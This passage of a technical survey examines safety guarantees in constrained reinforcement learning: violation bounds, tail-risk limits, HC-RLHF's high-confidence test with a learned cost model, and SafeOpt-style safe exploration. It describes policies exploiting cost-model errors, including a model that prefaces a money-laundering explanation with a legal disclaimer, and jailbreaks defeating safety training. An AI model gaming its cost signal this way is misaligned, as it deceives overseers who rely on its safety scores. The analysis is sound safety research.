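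Therefore, once its violation is penalized this way, no policy can beat the comparator by more than estimation error, so an unsafe episode cannot make up for a poor one. The algorithm needs ξ as an input, and the theorem applies to the sequence of policies, with no separate guarantee for the last one.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Developers usually deploy the last policy that training produces, so several recent papers seek last-iterate guarantees, which apply directly to that policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) improves the analysis of the regularized method. For the final policy's error to fall below ε in a small unknown environment, the guarantee now requires on the order of ε^(−6) episodes instead of ε^(−14). For ε = 0.1, that is one million episodes instead of 100 trillion, ignoring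 constant factors. The paper also extends the guarantee to large environments in which a limited set of features determines rewards, costs and transitions.

Lu and colleagues count evaluations of the policy's gradient instead of episodes. Their primal-dual method needs on the order of ε^(−3.5) evaluations, or about 3,200 for ε = 0.1. A version that nearly solves the policy problem before each update to the constraint's multiplier needs on the order of ε^(−2) in total. Unlike many earlier results, theirs do not assume that an episode can start in any situation with positive probability.

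These guarantees still allow a small violation. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, remove it by training against a stricter limit. In the regularized robot example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.95 brings the expected cost back to about 1. Earlier methods also left a margin between the training limit and the real one, but used it to offset the total violation, which works only if episodes under the limit can cancel those over it. Zuo and colleagues shrink the margin slowly enough to cover the error in each later episode. Strong violation then stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, while strong reward regret grows like T^(5/6).

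The constant can be very large. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase, whose length grows at least like H⁹. In the experiments H is 5, which gives about two million episodes even if every other factor is 1. The experiments also multiply the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it is too conservative. The algorithm kept violations near zero with this smaller margin, but the theorem doesn't cover a margin that small.

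A learner needs prior information to avoid even the early violations. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume a known policy that meets the limit with margin ξ. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, and it falls back on the known policy whenever its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. In the one-step version of the problem, they prove that the number of fallback episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

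With high probability, every policy the learner uses then has an expected cost within the limit. Regret over K episodes is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, where d is the number of features that describe a situation and action. With d = H = 10 and ξ = 1, this bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants.

| Method | Strong reward regret | Strong violation | Final policy covered | Known safe policy needed |
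|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | √T | √T | no | no |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | √T | √T | no | yes |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | yes | no |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T | √T | no | no |
| Kitamura and colleagues | √T | 0 | for cost only | yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6) | nearly constant | yes | no |

*Rates are for T episodes and leave out constants and logarithms.*

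### What low strong violation still allows

A bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can be seriously unsafe. If the total violation is at most R, at most R/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes and R = 1,000, up to 10,000 episodes can exceed it by 0.1, or up to 100 can exceed it by 10.

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot avoid violating the constraint at times during learning. Müller and colleagues (2024) explain that it cannot know an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. To avoid unsafe actions entirely, the learner needs a safe starting point and a way to predict whether untried actions are safe.

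Strong violation prevents a cautious policy from offsetting a reckless one, but harmless outcomes can still offset disasters under a single policy, because C(π) is an average over everything that can happen under that policy. If a policy has a 1% chance per episode of a disaster with cost 10 and otherwise has zero cost, its expected cost is 0.1. Under a limit of 0.1, it has no weak or strong violation in any episode. Over 1,000 episodes, it causes about ten disasters while still satisfying a guarantee of zero violation.

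### Limits on chance, steps and tails

The phrase "with high probability" in the theorem by Kitamura and colleagues does not rule out these disasters, because it again refers to the learner's estimates and not to single episodes. A developer could instead limit the probability of a high-cost episode, for example by requiring that the cost exceed 0.1 in at most 5% of episodes. This constraint would still allow the disaster in 5% of episodes, however severe it was.

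Limits can also apply to each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) defines safety backwards from the last step, and a situation counts as safe only if it has at least one safe action. The comparator is the best policy that never leaves the resulting set of safe situations and actions. Kitamura and colleagues object that per-step limits can be too strict. For example, a drone can briefly use a lot of energy as long as it doesn't run out of battery.

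Per-step limits can also be too loose if they apply to expected cost. A limit of 0.1 on each step's expected cost allows each step a 1% chance of a disaster with a cost of 10. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists several limits that depend on the spread of the cost, including conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 10% level, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. In the disaster example, the worst 10% consists of the 1% with a cost of 10 and another 9% with no cost, so the CVaR is 1, ten times the expected cost. Limiting the CVaR to 0.1 would require a disaster rate of at most 0.1%.

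The CVaR in the disaster example depends on the exact definition used. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at or above its 90th percentile. In the example that percentile is 0, so every episode qualifies and the formula returns the mean of 0.1. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a definition that averages over exactly the worst 10% of outcomes and gives the correct value of 1.

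### The price of a tighter limit

Tightening a limit lowers the comparator's value, so the same regret then certifies less reward. For limits on expected cost, Zuo and colleagues bound this drop in value by mixing two policies. When the limit is tightened by m, the mixture follows the Slater policy a fraction m/ξ of the time and the old comparator otherwise. The mixture meets the new limit, so the comparator's value falls by at most m/ξ times the difference in reward between the two policies.

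For the robot, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 reduces the comparator's value from 0.5 to 0.4, exactly the amount this bound allows. When the Slater gap is small, tightening the limit can remove a much larger share of the comparator's value. If the slow route had a cost of 0.9, the comparator could take the fast route only 9% of the time. Tightening the limit by 0.05 would halve its value, and tightening it by more than 0.1 would leave no policy that met it.

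The mixing argument fails for tail limits. The fast route has a CVaR of 2 and the slow route has a CVaR of 0, but taking each in half the episodes still gives a CVaR of 2, because the worst 10% of episodes all use the fast route. To keep CVaR at 1, the robot can take the fast route in only 5% of episodes.

| Type of limit | Largest allowed chance of a disaster costing 10 (limit 0.1) | Value of the robot's comparator (limit 1) |
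|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1% | 0.50 |
| Over the limit in at most 5% of episodes | 5% | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| No episode over the limit | 0 | 0 |

The second and third limits reduce the robot's reward by the same amount, but the tail limit allows a fiftieth as many disasters. A tail limit at the 10% level still restricts only the average over the worst 10% of episodes, so a disaster with a cost of 1,000 could happen once in 100,000 episodes without breaking it.

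Tetteh and Fleming measured how far standard algorithms are from meeting a limit on tail cost. They trained five algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on expected cost, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The tail cost, which is the average over the worst ten episodes, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task had even a mean cost within the limit. That one had a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, and it earned about a ninth as much reward as the best policies on the same task.

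These figures could also understate the tail, because 100 episodes would miss a disaster with a 1% chance 37% of the time.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation among many hazards, including penalties based on the worst recent episodes. Reward collapsed towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130. This doesn't establish how much reward must be given up to meet a tail limit, since training may have missed a better policy.

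In simulated running tasks, by contrast, several methods brought the tail within the limit and kept most of the reward, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit on expected cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, but in navigation the safe episodes were either rare or earned little.

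## Certificates computed with a learned cost

When developers train a language model under a constraint, the cost of a response is a judgement of how harmful it is. Developers usually train a second model to predict that judgement, so a theorem can bound only the predicted cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), with a theorem short enough to check part by part.

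### Safe RLHF

HC-RLHF builds on the method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model that scores more harmful answers higher. A Lagrangian method then trains the policy to maximise mean reward while keeping the mean learned cost at or below 0.

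Dai and colleagues first apply the constraint to every response to every prompt. They then limit the mean cost instead, because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every possible response. Over three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Safe RLHF does not account for sampling error in the constraint. It tracks a moving average of the learned cost, which can fall below 0 by chance. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average over 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.9.

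### The Seldonian framework and the safety test

HC-RLHF deals with sampling error through the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm a, given random data D, must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour and a tolerated failure probability δ. In one of their examples, the algorithm adjusts insulin doses in a simulator, and g is the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. The algorithm never increased it in 200 trials. Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

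In HC-RLHF, g is the policy's mean learned cost minus a threshold τ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy to maximise reward while keeping the mean learned cost plus K standard deviations at or below τ.
3. Sample the trained policy's responses to the test prompts, score them with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the mean.
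4. Return the policy if the bound is within the threshold, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The margin in the second step makes the policy more likely to pass the test. With a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives K ≈ 0.5, so training targets a mean cost half a standard deviation below the threshold. The upper bound in the third step, from Student's t-test, is the sample mean plus about 1.28 standard errors, or 0.2 above the sample mean if costs have a standard deviation of 10.

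According to the theorem, if the sample mean is normally distributed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns either no policy or one whose mean learned cost on the prompt distribution is at most τ. This holds because the algorithm can return a policy whose mean learned cost exceeds τ only if the confidence bound falls below the true mean, which has probability at most δ.

As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, so it matches the theorem only when τ = 0. Subtracting τ from each score fixes this.

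Returning no policy counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned one would satisfy the theorem. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer left without a policy might go back to the base model, but the test does not bound that model's cost. The probability also applies to the whole procedure, not to the policies that pass. If training always produced a policy with a cost slightly above the limit, the test would pass just under 10% of them. The theorem would still hold, even though every policy the algorithm returned would break the limit.

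With 4,000 prompts, such violations are likely to be small. If the standard deviation is 10, a policy 0.2 above the threshold passes about 0.5% of the time, and one 0.5 above passes about five times in a million.

The guarantee also covers only one run. A developer who retrains after each failure and tests on new prompts each time could have up to a 41% chance of accepting an unsafe policy within five attempts. Reusing the same test prompts would remove the guarantee, because later policies would depend on earlier results.

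### The same cost model in training and testing

Testing on new prompts can detect overfitting to the training prompts, but not errors in the cost model, because the test uses the same cost model as training. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of −10 to any answer that opens with a legal warning, even if the answer then explains how to commit a crime. Training favours such answers because they earn high reward at low cost. The policy then gives the same kind of answer to the 4,000 new prompts and passes the test. A larger test set would tighten the bound without correcting the cost model's error.

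*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer of this kind from a Safe RLHF model. When asked how to launder money through a business, the model said that this was highly illegal and not recommended, but then described transferring the money through a series of accounts.

The policy's mean true cost equals its mean learned cost plus the cost model's average error on the policy's own responses. The theorem bounds only the mean learned cost. The average error can grow as training moves the policy away from the responses that people labelled, as with any learned reward.

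Cost models make many errors even without this pressure. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds agreed with 85.83% of the safety labels and 70.44% of the harmlessness rankings in its test data. Pandit and colleagues had experts review 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of them as safe, and the experts judged 8 of those unsafe. The experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 responses safe, so most of the cost model's errors were rejections of safe responses, of which there were at least 620.

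### What a cost of zero means

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. As with rewards, adding the same amount to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. However, it shifts every policy's mean cost, which the theorem compares with a fixed threshold. A policy with a mean cost of 3 exceeds a threshold of 0, but subtracting 4 from every score lowers its mean to −1 without changing how well the cost model fits the comparisons. A similar shift is possible for any policy and any threshold, so the comparisons alone can't determine whether a policy meets the threshold.

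Safe RLHF fixes the zero with its safety labels. It adds a term to the loss for each labelled response,

−ln σ(s · c(x, y)),

where σ is the logistic function, c(x, y) is the learned cost of response y to prompt x, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. This treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful, whose cost is 0. Shifting the scores now changes the loss. For a harmful response with a cost of 2, the term is 0.13. Subtracting 4 from its cost raises the term to 2.13. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of boundary response and defines a response as safe exactly when its learned cost is at most 0.

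Chittepu and colleagues (2025) drop these terms, which they say artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. But they keep 0 as a threshold, and in their plots they treat responses with costs above it as harmful.

Without the labels, the zero point would depend on details of training. Some versions of Safe RLHF's cost model include a small penalty on squared scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the comparisons, so without the labels this penalty alone would determine that constant, however small the penalty's weight. The sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero, so a cost of 0 would mean "as harmful as the average training response". If the network could shift each prompt's scores separately, the scores for each prompt's responses would average zero, even if all those responses were harmful.

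A later paper by some of the same researchers is consistent with the learned cost scale having its zero near the average response. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also trained a cost model on comparisons alone. Before any safety training, their starting model had a mean learned cost of about 0, and the cost model classified 55% of its responses as safe. On such a scale, the trained policy only has to be no more harmful on average than the model it started from to meet a threshold of 0.

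One remedy is to test the difference in learned cost between the new policy and the reference policy on the same prompts. The unknown shifts then cancel, even if they differ between prompts. The insulin example used a similar relative measure. This test would bound the change in learned cost, which would mean little for safety if the reference policy were itself harmful.

### Means, tails and changing prompts

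Even with a perfect cost model and a meaningful zero, a limit on the mean cost lets mild responses offset severe ones. If 10% of responses have a cost of +20 and 90% have a cost of −5, the mean is −2.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the mean is about −2.35, so the policy passes at τ = 0. The training constraint is stricter because it adds half a standard deviation to the mean. Here that is about 3.7, which brings the total above 0, so the policy would fail. But if the milder responses had a cost of −8, the policy would satisfy that constraint too, even though 10% of its responses would still have a cost of +20.

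This can happen with real models. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports a learned cost of −0.58 ± 16.70 for the version of its model that it calls optimal under a limit of 0. If costs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, about 49% of responses would exceed that limit, but the model would still pass HC-RLHF's test with 4,000 prompts.

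The normality assumption matters less, because the average of 4,000 scores is close to normal unless a few rare scores are enormous. For example, if one response in 10,000 scores 10,000 and the rest score −0.5, the true mean is about 0.5 and the policy should fail. A sample of 4,000 misses the rare response 67% of the time, and the policy then passes, so the test's error rate is at least 67%, not 10%.

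Chittepu and colleagues (2025) point out that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test if costs have known limits. This removes the assumption of normality but gives a modestly looser bound. With costs clipped to between −30 and 30, the bound lies about 1.0 above the sample mean, compared with 0.2 for the t-test at a standard deviation of 10.

The assumption that prompts do not change is harder to remove. Suppose the mean cost is −3 on ordinary prompts and +15 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The overall mean is −2.1 when jailbreaks make up 5% of prompts, but +1.5 when they make up 25%. Users can cause this change by sharing a jailbreak that works. Chittepu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such changes can weaken the guarantee. When Pandit and colleagues tried 120 unseen jailbreaks on a Safe RLHF model, 98 of the responses were unsafe according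 to their own cost model.

### The evidence for HC-RLHF

To check the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every run returned a policy. They again used the learned cost to judge safety, and no policy had a mean cost above 0 on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs without a failure would happen only 4% of the time. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. And since every policy passed, the experiment did not show whether the test rejects unsafe ones.

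A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run for each.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within threshold | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF within threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Chittepu and colleagues (2025) note that one run is too few to estimate a failure rate. The margin in the training constraint could explain the difference, since it lowers the mean cost further whether or not a test follows.

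Comparisons by a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, do not depend on the learned cost. On 100 unseen prompts, the judge rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46% of the time, more harmful 29% of the time and equal 25% of the time. If the two were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A second model gave a similar result, with 49% wins and 33% losses. These comparisons are relative, so a response can win and still be harmful.

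HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, by 55% to 30%. A stricter cost limit would not by itself make responses more helpful, but HC-RLHF uses a different training algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which may explain part of both differences.

HC-RLHF still improves on the earlier methods. It trains and tests the policy on separate data, limits how often a policy passes the test because of sampling error, and can end without returning a policy. None of this depends on where the score comes from, so the same test would work with a better measure of harm.

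### Other certificates

HC-RLHF keeps the limit on expected cost and adds a confidence level to it. Later descriptions can make this guarantee sound broader than it is. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the limit on expected cost with a "high-confidence probabilistic safety guarantee".

Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, which fixes the zero of the cost scale, and score each response between 0 and 1. They replace the changing weight on cost with a fixed penalty λ on any excess of the mean cost over a limit d. By their theorem, if rewards are at most R in size and λ ≥ R/ε, the best policy under this objective has a mean learned cost of at most d + ε. In the proof, they assume in passing that the comparator's mean reward is not negative. Without that assumption,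 λ must be twice as large, so with R = 10 and λ = 30 (a value of λ they tried), the allowed excess would be 0.67 on a scale that only goes up to 1.

The theorem also describes an exact optimum, not the policy that training produces. The experiments are more encouraging. People judged the new model's response less harmful in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 455, with 40 ties.

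Chittepu and colleagues (2026) compare the new policy's whole distribution of learned costs with the reference policy's. They aim for stochastic dominance, which here means that the new policy's cost is no higher at any percentile. Adding the same amount to every cost doesn't change this comparison, but adding different amounts for different prompts can.

The constraint they train with is weaker than dominance because it requires only that the improvements add up to at least a set amount. If the cost fell by 20 over the lower 90% of the distribution and rose by 50 over the top 10%, the improvements would total 18 (0.9 × 20). This would meet their minimum of 10 even though the worst responses had become much worse. Their bound on tail cost therefore holds in full only if such reversals disappear, which they say typically happens as training converges. In their experiments, a version weighted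 towards the tail had a higher mean learned cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to make responses safe with probability approaching one, which is much stronger than limiting the mean cost. The method works while the model generates text and doesn't change its weights. Safety again means satisfying limits on a cost that the system can query, so the guarantee is reliable only to the extent that this cost measures safety accurately.

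| Method | What it limits | What fixes the scale | Held-out test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | mean learned cost | human safety labels | no |
| HC-RLHF | mean learned cost | nothing explicit | yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | mean learned cost | human safety labels | no |
| Chittepu and colleagues (2026) | distribution of learned cost | the reference policy | no |

### Testing with human labels

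HC-RLHF's test would measure harm itself if people, rather than the cost model, scored the responses. For each held-out prompt, raters would label one response from the finished policy as 1 if harmful and 0 if safe. The mean would be the share of harmful responses, so zero would mean there were none. Exact binomial bounds could replace the t-test, which would remove the need to assume normality. If raters found no harmful responses among 4,000, the developer could state with 90% confidence that the rate was below 0.06%. If they found 98, or 2.45%, the bound would be about 2.8%.

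Such a certificate would still depend on the raters and the prompts. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. A simple rate of harmful responses also weights them all equally, although raters could score severity instead.

Having raters label 4,000 responses for every candidate policy is expensive, but a learned classifier can reduce the work. The classifier labels all 4,000, raters label a random 400, and the developer corrects the classifier's rate by the average difference on those 400. If the classifier and raters disagree on 10% of responses, the correction adds about 2 percentage points of uncertainty at 90% confidence, which is acceptable for a target of 10% but too much for a target of 0.1%.

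*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates a machine's toxicity score against human scores so that the limit applies to the tail of the human scores. It also studies how disagreement between the two scores affects the cost of control. This calibration applies to the model whose responses people scored. If a developer then trains the model against the machine score, people have to score new responses, because training can change how the two scores are related.

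## Comparators in safe exploration

HC-RLHF tests a policy after training and before release. That is too late if training can do damage, as when a robot tries controller settings that make it crash. In safe exploration, the learner must find a good option while trying only safe ones. This requirement is stricter than a limit on expected cost, which permits some disastrous trials, and it rules out some comparators.

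### Why the best safe option may be out of reach

Take a controller with one setting between 0 and 1. Settings from 0 to 0.4 are safe, and the best of them has a value of 0.6. Settings between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe. Settings from 0.6 to 1 are safe again, and the best of them has a value of 1. At the start, the learner knows only that setting 0 is safe.

If safety changes gradually with the setting, the learner can test 0, infer that nearby settings are also safe, test those, and work its way up to 0.4. It has to stop there because its measurements up to 0.4 would be exactly the same if every setting above 0.4 were unsafe, and it must be safe in that case too.

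*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore compares the learner with the best setting in the safely reachable set. This set contains the settings that a learner could certify as safe from its starting point by trying only settings already certified. In the example, a learner that finds the setting worth 0.6 has zero regret. The comparator gap is 0.4, and more experiments of the same kind cannot reduce it.

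### SafeOpt step by step

Berkenkamp and colleagues extend SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, to problems with several safety constraints. Write f(x) for the performance of setting x and g(x) for its safety margin, so that x is safe when g(x) ≥ 0. The margin could be a drone's smallest distance to an obstacle during a test flight. Each experiment gives noisy measurements of both. The algorithm works as follows:

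1. Start from a safe seed, a set of settings known in advance to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar values. It gives each setting an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and the learner uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x).
3. Enlarge the safe set. If l(x) is the lower end of the interval for the margin at a safe setting x, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, add every x′ with l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ 0.
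4. Find the settings in the safe set that could still turn out to be the best, and those whose measurement could certify new settings.
5. Test the most uncertain of these candidates, then return to step 2.

Suppose the margin in the example is 0.4 at setting 0 and falls by 1 per unit, reaching zero at 0.4. The user supplies L = 2, and the learner can measure margins to within ε = 0.02. From setting 0, it can certify every setting up to (0.4 − 0.02)/2 = 0.19. The margin there is 0.21, so the learner can certify another 0.095. Each step is half as long as the one before, so the safe set grows towards 0.38 but never past it. The safe set can't jump over the unsafe settings, because if L is correct, every setting within the certified distance of a safe one is also safe.

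For one constraint, a single round of this expansion is

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) − ε − L|x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x′ in S}.

The safely reachable set is found by applying R_ε repeatedly, starting from the safe seed, until the set stops changing. The comparator's value is the maximum of f over that set.

The theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting the algorithm tests is safe, and after enough experiments, the setting it recommends performs within ε of the comparator. For example, with 1,000 reachable settings, an accuracy of 0.1, noise of 0.1 and a smoothness bound of 10 (explained below), the theorem requires more than 17 million experiments. Real applications usually allow only a few, so in practice the safety part matters more than the performance part.

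The comparator also depends on the value of L the user enters. Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse a finite list of settings, so suppose the learner can choose only multiples of 0.1. With L = 1, the true rate of change, it can certify settings up to 0.3. With L = 2, it can certify settings only up to 0.2, because the margin of 0.2 there certifies only another 0.09. If 0.3 is the setting worth 0.6, the more cautious L removes it from the comparator's options, and the learner can still have zero regret because it is measured against a worse benchmark.

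### Changing what counts as reachable

SafeOpt assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial begins. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption, because a robot's state usually changes gradually during a trial, so a monitor can step in before anything breaks. The algorithm has three stages. It first explores settings from the robot's normal starting state, as SafeOpt does. Then it also varies the starting state to learn which settings keep the robot safe from which states, and these settings serve as backup policies. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones, and switches to a backup policy if the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work. When it discovers a new safe region, it goes back to the first two stages.

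In the example, GoSafe could try setting 0.8 directly. If it tried 0.5 instead, the backup policy would take over before the robot crashed. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the robot's dynamics, the learner converges to the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. This would reduce the comparator gap from 0.4 to zero. They also tested the method on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

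Relying on a backup works only when danger develops slowly enough for the backup to help. A doctor, for example, can't take back a dose that a patient has already absorbed. For such a problem, the comparator must be the one SafeOpt uses.

Limits on how the system can move can also shrink the reachable set. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that must visit a place to measure whether it is safe. A place counts as reachable only if the robot can get there safely and then return to a known safe set within a fixed time. Suppose that set contains only the starting point and the robot has 10 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it can go at most 5 metres away and still return in time, so the comparator ignores everything farther away. The robot can go farther if it can add new resting places to the safe set as it explores.

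Prajapat and colleagues assume that the robot's dynamics are known and only the safety constraint is unknown. They prove that, with high probability, the robot stays safe throughout and explores everything it can reach and return from with a margin of ε. The number of measurements needed does not depend on how finely the user divides the space. With the numbers used above for SafeOpt, this makes the bound on measurements at least a thousand times smaller.

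The comparator here partly depends on the learner, because it uses the set of resting places the learner has found by the end. This is less of a problem than the moving benchmarks in preference learning, because the set can only grow. A learner that matches the final comparator has therefore also matched the one defined by the initial safe set.

One assumption excludes systems that cannot turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, with an obstacle somewhere along its path. To locate the obstacle exactly, the pendulum has to approach it, and by then it can't avoid a collision. A safe learner has to stop well before the obstacle, so it can't match a comparator that includes every safe position. Many cars, wheeled robots and drones can be steered precisely enough to satisfy the assumption.

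### When the safety bound is wrong

The safety part of SafeOpt's theorem depends on the width of the intervals, and therefore on β. A standard choice is

β = B + (a term for measurement noise),

where B is an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel is the user's rule for how strongly the values at two settings are related, and the norm measures how irregular a function is relative to that rule. For common kernels, fast oscillations make it large. The user has to supply B before the first experiment. Entering 2.5 when the true norm is 10 narrows each side of every interval by 7.5σ(x), and the learner may then certify settings that are unsafe.

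Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with δ = 0.01. They also tested the shortcut of setting β = 2. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had used a shortcut like this in place of a valid bound.

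| Method | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

*Final performance is measured from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).*

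With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the permitted 1%, but the theorem applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the rate was 13 times the permitted rate. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. The wrong bound also gave better final performance than the correct one and let far more runs start, so users who adjust B until the algorithm works well are likely to make it too small.

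Setting B very high for safety doesn't work well either, because more than two thirds of the runs could not start when B was twice the true norm. Even a correct B is not enough if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues used a kernel whose length scale was four times too long, which overstated the similarity between distant settings, unsafe runs appeared again.

The deeper problem is that nobody knows how to choose B. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound. The failure probability δ does not include the chance that B is wrong.

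The last row of the table is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next experiment, but not to decide what is safe. If the measured margin at x is y, the noise is at most E, and the margin changes by at most L per unit, then the margin at x′ is at least

y − E − L|x − x′|.

LoSBO certifies x′ when this number is at least zero. If L and E are correct, every setting it tests is safe with certainty, whatever kernel and β the user chooses.

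In the running example, a measured margin of 0.4 with noise of at most 0.02 certifies settings up to 0.19 when L = 2. If the margin could actually fall by 4 per unit, settings beyond 0.095 might be unsafe. The guarantee therefore still depends on a number the user supplies, though an engineer can more easily relate a maximum rate of change to a real machine. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a user who doesn't know the function could not do. Estimating L from measurements is also risky, because the learner would need to know which measurements were safe to take.

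LoSBO also lacks the other half of SafeOpt's theorem, since its safety proof does not cover how much of the reachable set the learner will explore. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores too little in some unusual cases, but they saw none in their tests, where LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt given the correct bound.

Another approach estimates the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the optimisation, so the user doesn't need to know a tight bound in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. But with common kernels, a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a sharp dip between the tested settings, and such a dip can make the norm arbitrarily large. Any safety guarantee based on an estimated norm therefore needs a further assumption about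 how the measured part of the function relates to the rest.

### Comparators that restart after the damage

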